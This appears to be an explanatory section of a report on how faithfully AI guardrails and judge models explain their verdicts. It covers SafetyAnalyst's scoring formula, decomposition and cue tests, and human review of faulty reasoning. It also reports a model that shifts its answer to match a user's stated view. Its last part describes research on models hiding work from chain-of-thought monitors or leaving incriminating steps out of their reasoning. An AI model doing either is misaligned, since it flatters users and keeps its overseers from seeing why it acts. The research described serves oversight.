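A guardrail that writes both its reasoning and its verdict can produce the verdict without using the reasoning. Some systems prevent this by having a language model describe the case in a fixed format, then using a formula or lookup table to turn the description into a verdict. *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to classify requests to chatbots.

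### From a list of harms to a score

SafetyAnalyst assumes that the chatbot gives a helpful answer to the request. A language model lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone the answer might affect. For each stakeholder, it lists actions that might harm them, sorted into 16 categories such as privacy and violence, and then the effects of each action. It labels each effect by likelihood (low, medium or high), severity (from minor to major) and whether it would happen immediately or later. A second model lists benefits in the same way. Both are 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained on the lists, or trees, that larger models wrote for about 19,000 prompts.

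A formula then adds up every effect of every action on every stakeholder:

H = Σ γ · W(action) · W(likelihood) · W(severity) · W(immediacy)

The W terms are weights between 0 and 1, except that the action weight for a benefit is −1. γ contains the discounts for benefits and for delayed effects. The request counts as unsafe if the harm score H is above zero. The formula has 28 adjustable weights, 16 of them for the action categories. Li and colleagues fitted them to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, and developers can change them by hand.

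The tree below, for the lease request, is invented, and so are its weights. Privacy has a weight of 0.5 and violence 0.8. Likelihood counts as 1 if high, 0.4 if medium and 0.05 if low. Severity counts as 1 if major and 0.8 if significant. Benefits have a discount of 0.2, and every effect is immediate, with a weight of 1.

| Stakeholder | Action | Effect | Likelihood | Severity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
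| Other occupant | Privacy violation | Lasting fear at home | Medium | Significant | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Other occupant | Violence | Injury | Low | Major | 0.8 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.04 |
| Tenant | Getting back in | Recovers belongings | High | Significant | −1 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = −0.16 |

The total is 0.04, so the request is unsafe. If the model had rated lasting fear as unlikely, the first row would contribute 0.02 and the total would be −0.10, so the request would be safe.

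Real trees are far larger, but some scores are just as close to zero. For the prompt "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", SafetyAnalyst's score was −0.05, so it correctly classified the prompt as safe. Several of the harms in that tree contributed 0.07 each, so one more harm of that size would have reversed the verdict.

SafetyAnalyst's average F1 across public test sets was 0.81, compared with 0.72 for WildGuard, the best of the other specialised guardrails, and 0.82 for GPT-4. The average depends heavily on two large test sets that supply 88% of the prompts, and WildGuard did better on all the others. About 90% of the prompts also come from sets that contain only unsafe requests, where a classifier that flagged everything would score a perfect 1. The average therefore mostly reflects how well SafetyAnalyst catches unsafe requests, and much less how often it flags harmless ones. SafetyAnalyst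 took about 6 seconds per prompt, while WildGuard took 0.2.

### What the formula guarantees

SafetyAnalyst's formula calculates the verdict from the trees alone, so the verdict always follows from them. Ordinary judge models are much less consistent. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports how much of the variation in a model's overall verdicts can be explained by its own ratings on separate criteria. The share ranges from 10% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 74% for GPT-4o mini, compared with 100% by design for SafetyAnalyst.

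A developer can also trace a change in the verdict exactly. If swapping "she" for "he" in the lease request lowered the score by 0.14, the developer could see which entries changed and how much each contributed to the drop.

The guarantee does not cover how the model fills in the tree. Suppose the words "without a key" lead the model to classify the lease request as dangerous before it has listed any stakeholders. It could then rate lasting fear as medium rather than low, and either rating would be defensible. The formula would turn that early classification into a number, and the phrase behind it would not appear in the tree.

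Psychologists call a similar tendency in people the halo effect, where an overall impression affects ratings that should be separate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found signs of it in 12 models that scored essays on several traits. After a statistical adjustment, a model's scores on different traits still had an average correlation of 0.26, about the level of the human raters most prone to the effect. One precaution is to ask about each criterion separately, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does. SafetyAnalyst partly does this by using different models for the harms and the benefits, but a single model still generates all the harms.

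The model can also raise the score by listing more harms. Based on the average counts Li and colleagues report, SafetyAnalyst lists roughly 210 harmful effects for a harmful prompt and 90 for a harmless one, but nearly the same number of benefits for both. This may be because dangerous requests affect more people in more ways, but a model that had already classed a request as dangerous could produce the same pattern by searching harder for people it could harm.

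Some labels in the tree hardly affect the verdict. Randomly shuffling the severity labels lowered F1 on ordinary prompts from one test set only from 90.9 to 90.7, while shuffling the likelihood labels lowered it to 82.0. An auditor who read "major" next to an effect might assume its severity had decided the case, but the fitted weights treat all severities above minor alike. The published formula also has no weight for the kind of effect, so a death and a bout of anxiety count the same if their other labels match.

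Training is another reason a tree may not match the text it describes. Users sometimes disguise a harmful request, for example as fiction. To prepare SafetyAnalyst for this, Li and colleagues added 13,838 disguised prompts to the training data and paired each with the tree that a larger model had written for the plain version. This teaches SafetyAnalyst to respond to the underlying request, which is sensible for a filter, but no model analysed the disguised text to write those trees. If someone presented the lease request as a scene in a screenplay, the tree might list the danger to the other occupant and never mention the screenplay. An auditor reading that tree could not tell whether SafetyAnalyst had recognised a disguise or misread a real script.

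Nor can a sum easily represent an overriding rule like E3, because enough small benefits can outweigh any harm.

The trees do make omissions visible. SafetyAnalyst failed on a request for a post urging parents to feed honey to babies under one because its tree left out the physical harm to the babies. A reviewer who knew that honey is dangerous at that age could find the omission at once. In a survey, however, ordinary readers judged only 54% of the harmful effects in SafetyAnalyst's trees to be plausible.

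### The same structure in engineering

Car makers have long combined ratings by rule. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate three things: how badly it could injure someone (severity, S), how often the situation arises (exposure, E), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (controllability, C). A table converts the ratings into a risk class. For ratings of 1 and above, the table amounts to adding the three numbers:

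| S + E + C | Risk class |
|---|---|
| 10 | D (strictest) |
| 9 | C |
| 8 | B |
| 7 | A |
| 6 or less | QM (ordinary quality management is enough) |

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, on this work. Its benchmark contains 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about a car that accelerates or produces torque unintentionally. The models first described the hazard, then gave the ratings, which were used to look up the class in the table. Certified engineers wrote the reference answers.

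The researchers conclude that models write plausible hazard narratives but are unreliable at classifying risk. When the prompt included worked examples, the models' narratives named nearly all the people at risk, scoring at least 0.956 out of 1. But no model scored above 0.200 for matching the chain of events in the engineers' description. In one case the model lost marks partly for writing "straight urban road" where the engineers' description has a downhill road, although the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope. A low score therefore doesn't always mean the narrative was implausible.

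The classification results are poor. The best macro-F1 for the risk class was 0.261. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Simple hand-written rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

The model was weakest at rating controllability. In one example, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h as a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated the case S3, E4 and C1, which adds up to 8 and gives class B. The model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but chose C3, which gives class D. Every later step was correct, but the result would still have imposed the strictest safety requirements on the wrong hazard.

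Asking the models to write out their reasoning usually made the classification worse. Macro-F1 for the risk class fell in seven of the nine models, and GPT-5.5's went from 0.261 to 0.122. Accuracy nevertheless rose in most of them. With chain of thought, the models wrongly assigned 41.0% of class A, B and C cases to QM, up from 14.9%. If QM is the most common class, choosing it more often raises accuracy even as the models miss more real hazards. Written reasoning did help the models estimate how quickly the car must respond to a fault. Some of the models may have reasoned internally under both prompts, so the comparison shows only the effect of asking for written reasoning.

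Wu and colleagues measured correctness, not faithfulness. The model that chose C3 may have described its thinking accurately. The researchers inferred from its output that it had focused too much on the severity of a collision. With a fixed table, a reviewer still knows where to look, since any wrong class must come from a wrong rating.

Accident investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to code the human errors behind an aviation accident and the conditions that led to them. One accident can have several codes. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained a small Llama model to read accident reports, write its reasoning and list the codes. On 100 test reports, training raised the share with exactly the right codes from 4% to 18% and the share with at least one correct code from 74% to 88%. Most of the trained model's explanations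 would therefore have accompanied a partly wrong list.

During training, a second language model graded the reasoning as good, okay or bad, and this grade determined part of the reward. The grader received the accident report and the reasoning but not the codes, so a model could earn this part of the reward with a sensible account of the accident even if its codes didn't follow from it.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. In one version of its system, a search algorithm chooses a combination of causes, such as icing and a communication breakdown, then a language model writes a story to fit it. The story cannot explain the choice, but the system also gives analysts links to similar reports and a score for how many parts of the combination have occurred in past incidents.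 Analysts can check both without trusting the model's prose.

### Answering sub-questions separately

If a model tends to fill in a form to match its initial judgment, one remedy is to hide the full case while it answers each part. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), which compared ordinary chain of thought with two ways of splitting up a question. For example, a model can work out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore by answering separately when each band formed, then comparing the years.

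In the first method, the model wrote the sub-questions and answers in one continuous text. In the second, called factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a fresh conversation without the original question, then received the answers and gave a final one. The tests used one model and 1,200 questions from four datasets:

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one text | Factored decomposition |
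|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answer changes after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Splitting the question into sub-questions made the final answer depend more on the written steps, whether or not the model answered the sub-questions in separate conversations. Only separate conversations made the answer less sensitive to the user's suggestion, which the model never mentioned in its reasoning, probably because a sub-question about when a band formed doesn't include the user's opinion. The suggestion still had some influence because the model saw the original question when it chose the sub-questions and again when it gave the final answer.

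For the lease request, one sub-question could be whether a person named on a lease may enter the home, and another whether changed locks suggest that an occupant wants to keep someone out. Neither contains "without a key", so the phrase could not affect those answers. But separation also loses relevant information. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without their context, and accuracy fell by about four points. Changed locks mean more when the person asking plans to enter while the occupant is at work, and a model that saw only the question about locks would not know about that plan.

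The model in that study is long out of date. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) later tested 12 open-weight models on tasks where a rule determines the answer from an intermediate step. In one task, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and then decides whether the claim is true. The researchers edited those answers so that the rule implied a different verdict, then gave them back to the model with the original claim.

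On the fact-checking task, the models' verdicts agreed with their own checklists 72% of the time on average, but agreed both before and after the checklist was edited only 49% of the time. Many verdicts that seemed to follow from the checklist therefore did not change when it did. The gap was similar in two other tasks, grading chemistry answers and predicting a computer program's output. Larger models did not always do better. The largest, with 235 billion parameters, gave an answer that matched its own step-by-step trace of a program in 74% of cases, but matched both before and after the trace was edited in only 16%, probably because it could work out the output directly from the code.

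When the model had to pass the checklist to an external program that applied the rule, the gap fell below three points in most cases. Somov and colleagues infer that much of the original problem came from difficulty in applying the rule. That may be true of adding up marks, but an external program also prevents the model from ignoring the checklist, so the smaller gap doesn't show whether the model had misapplied the rule or ignored the checklist. Either way, the result supports SafetyAnalyst's use of a formula for the final step.

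Training was less dependable. The researchers taught one model to prefer answers that followed the edited checklist. On fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its agreement with its own checklists from 72% to 93%, but the share that passed both checks fell from 31% to 29%. ConsisGuard's results left open this possibility, that a model could contradict itself less without relying more on what it writes. All 12 models ran without native reasoning and none of the tasks was safety classification, so guardrails may behave differently.

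### How faults combine

Suppose a pipeline has four layers, and each gives a faithful explanation for 90% of requests. (The figure is invented, since no study has established such a rate for a guardrail.) If the failures are independent, the chance that all four explanations are faithful is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

If each of four layers gave an unfaithful explanation for 10% of requests, and these failures were independent, about one request in three would have at least one unfaithful explanation in its record. Without independence, the share could be anywhere from 10%, if every layer failed on the same requests, to 40%, if the failures never overlapped.

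Failures are likely to overlap when the layers are similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer more often than chance, especially if they share a developer or an architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. These studies measured wrong answers, and unfaithful explanations may not cluster in the same way. But if several layers use one base model, a request that leads one layer to leave a cause of its decision out of its explanation could well have the same effect on the others.

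Layers can also tend to give unfaithful explanations on different requests. One layer may decide easy cases without using its reasoning, as some of the dependence tests suggest, which would make its explanations of those cases unfaithful. Another layer's explanations may be less faithful on complicated cases. *TriEx* (2026), which had models explain their moves in a game, found that the explanations became less faithful as the situation grew more complex. A pipeline with one layer of each kind would have fewer fully faithful records than it would if the layers' failures were independent.

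The 90% rate may not hold for the later layers. In a cascade, the requests that reach them tend to be harder than the average request a developer might have tested them on. If the first layer's rate stayed at 90% but the other three layers' rates were only 70% on the requests that reached them, the combined rate would be about 31%, assuming independence.

*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) argues that AI agents can pass unfaithful reasoning on to later steps and store it in memory. If one layer's fault leads to others in this way, an auditor can trust fewer of the remaining explanations. The chance that all four explanations are faithful stays the same, because the first failure already makes the record flawed. That chance depends only on how each layer performs when every earlier layer has been faithful.

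Even four faithful explanations may not explain the verdict. For example, the first layer might summarise the lease request as "The user wants to get into an ex-partner's home without a key" and explain that it kept the parts relevant to entry. The second layer sees only the summary and flags it under E1, because nothing in it suggests a right to enter. Both layers may have described their own decisions accurately, but the request was flagged because the summary left out the lease, and neither explanation mentions the lease. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues more generally that explanations of a system's components cannot account for all of its behaviour.

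No published study appears to have measured faithfulness across a complete safety pipeline. The existing experiments test one model or one handover, mostly on exam questions, essays and fact-checking. A fuller test could change what the first layer passes on, for example by restoring the lease to the summary, and follow the effect through each later layer to the final verdict. It could also replace an earlier layer's score with a random one, as *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) does to test whether a judge's score depends on an earlier score it should disregard. Researchers would have to run such tests on every layer with the same requests to find out how often a whole record is faithful.

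## Whether people can use the explanations to check or predict a classifier

A good explanation should help an auditor predict a guardrail's verdict on a slightly different request, even if the auditor cannot see inside the guardrail. Researchers call this property simulatability, and it depends on the reader as well as the explanation. Mayne and colleagues based their score on simulatability.

### Predicting the verdict on a changed request

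Suppose an auditor knows that the guardrail flagged the lease request, has read the trace about risk, and is considering two new versions. In the first, the user has lost the key and nobody has changed the locks. In the second, the locks have been changed, as in the original, but the user asks "How do I get in while she's at work?" and never mentions a key.

The trace lists the changed locks as a sign of risk, so the auditor would probably predict "allowed" for the lost key and "violates" for the other version. Someone who knew only the original verdict would probably predict "violates" for both, because they differ so little from the original.

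| | Lost key, same locks | Changed locks, no mention of a key |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the verdict alone | Violates | Violates |
| Prediction from the verdict and the trace | Allowed | Violates |
| Guardrail that applies E3 | Allowed | Violates |
| Guardrail that reacts to "without a key" | Violates | Allowed |

Reading the trace raises the auditor's score from one correct prediction to two if the guardrail applies E3, but lowers it from one to zero if the guardrail reacts to the phrase.

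An explanation can pass this test without being faithful. A trace about E3 would pass for the keyword guardrail as long as the phrase appeared in risky requests and no others. A faithful trace can also fail to help, because some verdicts are easy to guess. If a guardrail flagged a plan to steal a neighbour's laptop on Monday, a reader can predict without the trace that it will flag the same plan for Tuesday. The result also depends on which changes the experimenter tries and whether the reader knows enough about leases to follow the argument.

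### Training a model to write predictive explanations

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used simulatability as a training signal. The reader is a second language model, called the simulator. It sees a question and the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts how the first model would answer a changed version of the question. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful in the behavioural sense.

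In the main version, the original question contains a cue and the changed question is the same one without it. Suppose a guardrail flags a request that includes the sentence "Another moderator thinks this violates the policy", but allows the request without that sentence. If its trace mentions only E3, the simulator will expect "violates" both times and get the second verdict wrong. If, according to the trace, the lease would have led to approval without the other moderator's opinion, the simulator will correctly predict "allowed". A trace that attributes the verdict to the moderator's opinion when the sentence made no difference would also mislead the simulator, so the method discourages that error too.

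When the simulator fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning, with up to ten attempts, until the prediction comes out right. The rewritten text becomes a positive example and the original a negative one. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite, training minimises:

−R · log P(good) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − P(bad))

P(good) and P(bad) are the probabilities the model gives to each version of the reasoning together with its answer. The weight R is 5 if the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, compared with its prediction from the answer alone.

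A simulator that always assumed the cue had no effect would often be right, since most cues do not change most answers. Hase and Potts therefore use the geometric mean, or G-mean, of two rates:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-positive rate))

The positive cases here are the answers that the cue changed, so a simulator that never predicted such a change would have a recall and G-mean of zero. The table shows some of the results.

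| Model and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, recall on logic questions with cues | 12% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B, G-mean for cues in favour of an answer | 34% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B, G-mean for cues against an answer | 53% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-120b, accuracy added by the reasoning, varied logic questions | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, accuracy added by the reasoning, varied fairness questions | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |

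Recall on logic questions rose substantially, and the false-positive rate stayed below 3%. Telling a model about the test in its prompt helped much less than training. The gains extended to cues not seen in training, and accuracy usually fell by one or two points. Rewriting the reasoning worked better than reinforcement learning alone, which took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean that rewriting reached in two, and made the traces about a third longer.

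After training, models' explanations mentioned a cue's influence more often, but the cue still affected their answers. In one test, a woman asks whether it was unacceptable to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answers "no", but it answers "yes" when she leaves out her opinion. After training, it argues that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and still answers "no". If a guardrail wrote this, a developer could see that it was breaking its policy and work on fixing it.

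The model still had trouble with cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. It learned to report them in its training questions but not in new ones. This is surprising because, with only two options, evidence against one is evidence for the other. The failure would matter for moderation because people who want a request allowed often deny that it breaks a rule. For example, "My lawyer says this isn't trespassing" is a cue against the label "violates", and a guardrail trained this way might still not mention it in its explanation.

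The last two rows of the table come from a broader test, in which another model wrote the changed questions, for example by asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely. The reasoning became only slightly more useful in this test. On two other datasets, predictions improved because the model's answers became more regular, not because its reasoning became more informative, and on general-knowledge questions they did not improve. Hase and Potts also did not see skill at reporting cues carry over to the varied questions.

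A further experiment suggests why. When the cue appeared only in the changed question, the model had to guess which kind of cue to discuss. A guardrail would likewise have to anticipate an auditor's questions. Its trace on the lease request could mention the other occupant's consent, a court order, a landlord's permission or a child left inside, but it cannot cover every fact that would reverse the verdict.

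ConsisGuard's training rewards a trace for agreeing with its own verdict, whereas Hase and Potts's method checks the trace against what the model does on another input. A plausible but false explanation is much less likely to pass that check. But the method also trains the trace directly, which OpenAI chose not to do with gpt-oss-safeguard. Its cues are also artificial, because they are extra sentences that the trace can name, and a guardrail's bias about the sex of the people in a request would not appear in that form. Hase and Potts trained general models on exam and ethics questions and used a language model as the reader, so moderators might gain more or less from the same traces.

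### Whether readers notice faulty reasoning

Moderators rarely have time to test predictions, and most will read the explanation and decide whether to accept it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how well people do this. They showed each of 800 paid participants one case, made up of an image, a short description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning and verdict on whether an action was morally acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the label in an existing dataset and half contradicted it.

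GPT-4V wrote the reasoning, and reviewers checked it for gaps and errors. The researchers left some of it intact and put one fault into the rest:

- An omission removed a step that the argument needed.
- A contradiction reversed a step, so that it clashed with the others.
- A hallucination added a detail that was in neither the image nor the description.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

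| Reasoning | Reported an error | With a correct verdict | With an incorrect verdict | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 2.22 |

Participants missed about six in ten omissions but only about a third of the other faults. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating. Even so, 27.5% of participants shown an explanation with an omission missed it and gave a score of at least 5 for agreement or trust, about twice the share for either of the other faults.

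Trust correlated strongly (0.82) with agreement with the verdict. Whether the verdict was correct also affected trust more than the quality of the reasoning did. Trust averaged 3.10 when contradictory reasoning led to a correct verdict, but 1.97 when intact reasoning led to an incorrect one. This is partly reasonable, since someone who thinks a verdict is wrong has reason to distrust the system's next one. But it makes trust ratings a poor measure of whether an explanation is sound.

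Park and colleagues conclude that people who agree with a verdict examine its reasoning less. The figures in the middle columns fit equally well with the view that participants detected faulty reasoning about as well whether the verdict was correct or incorrect, but were more willing to report an error when they disagreed with the verdict. An omission raised error reports by 27 points when the verdict was correct and by 21 when it was incorrect, and a contradiction raised them by 51 and 55 points respectively. A moderator who already thinks the lease request is dangerous might accept a bad argument from E3, and one who sides with the tenant might reject a good one.

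Wording also affected how often participants reported errors. They did so in 50.4% of explanations full of words like "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% of those with words like "clearly" and "definitely", though their trust hardly differed. Readers may therefore scrutinize a trace less if it ends with an unqualified "so E3 applies" than if it describes the case as close.

### Why an unmentioned cue is harder to notice

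The omissions in this experiment left gaps in the argument. For example, deleting the sentences about the changed locks and the user's plan from the lease trace would make it jump from "E2 would normally allow help" to "E3 applies", and a careful reader could see that something was missing. But when a trace leaves out a cue that influenced the verdict, as many did in the cue tests, its argument can still be complete. Readers who miss most visible gaps are unlikely to suspect that such a cue affected the verdict.

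Language models have similar trouble. When Park and colleagues asked a model only whether the reasoning contained an error, it found 31% of omissions. Defining the three faults in the prompt raised this to 79%, while the model still wrongly flagged 20% of intact explanations. Telling it to look for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. These prompts help a reviewer find missing steps, but they would not reveal that "without a key" had decided the lease case, because a reviewer looking for hidden causes could just as easily suspect the word "ex" or the time of day. Rerunning the request without the phrase would show whether it had decided the case.

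It is less clear how often models leave out steps on their own. The paper reports omissions in 56% to 68% of the explanations from six models, but in a separate check on GPT-5.2, one of the six, it found faults of any kind in only 23% of explanations. The higher figures may be percentages of only the faulty explanations.

### How much visible reasoning reveals

Outside classification, developers read chains of thought mainly to catch misbehaviour by models that carry out tasks. Monitorability is the extent to which an overseer can detect such behaviour. In 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability* reported that reading the chain of thought was a better way to detect it than watching a model's actions alone, and that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Misbehaviour tended to be easier to detect when the chains were longer.

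The outlook has since worsened. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two abilities that could make the written reasoning less informative. One is solving problems without writing anything down, so that a model could keep its work out of the text a monitor reads. The other is controlling what the chain of thought contains, which could let a model omit incriminating steps.

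The ability to work without written reasoning rose as the perplexity of the base model fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens it is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · [log P(z₁) + log P(z₂ | z₁) + …] )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Developers try to lower perplexity in pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, so the usual way of improving models also reduces their need to reason in writing. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence for the same relationship and urges all the leading laboratories to publish their figures.

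Some changes to model architecture had a similar effect, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. These findings are less reassuring than OpenAI's from March 2026, which showed that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and got worse at it with more post-training. The November study calls the two abilities "imperfect proxies" for monitorability, but OpenAI still expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

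Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can fail to show a reader what influenced the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrates such failures in four models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Zaman and Srivastava similarly found traces that helped produce an answer without naming the cue behind it. However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training a model to keep information about its output in the chain of thought made its behaviour easier to predict on three safety benchmarks. The training also restored much of the monitorability that researchers had deliberately removed from other models. The loss of monitorability may therefore be partly reversible, if developers are willing to train the reasoning for this purpose.

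These trends concern models performing tasks, and they may not hold for classifiers. A monitor looks for signs that a model is doing something harmful, whereas a guardrail's auditor wants to know which facts and rules produced a label. Still, Na's small guardrails already label content well without writing any reasoning, and a guardrail built on a stronger base model might depend on its trace even less. Its verdicts could improve while its explanations became less useful for predicting them. A developer who replaces the base model could check for this by asking moderators to predict the verdicts on the same set of changed requests before and after the switch, with and without the traces.
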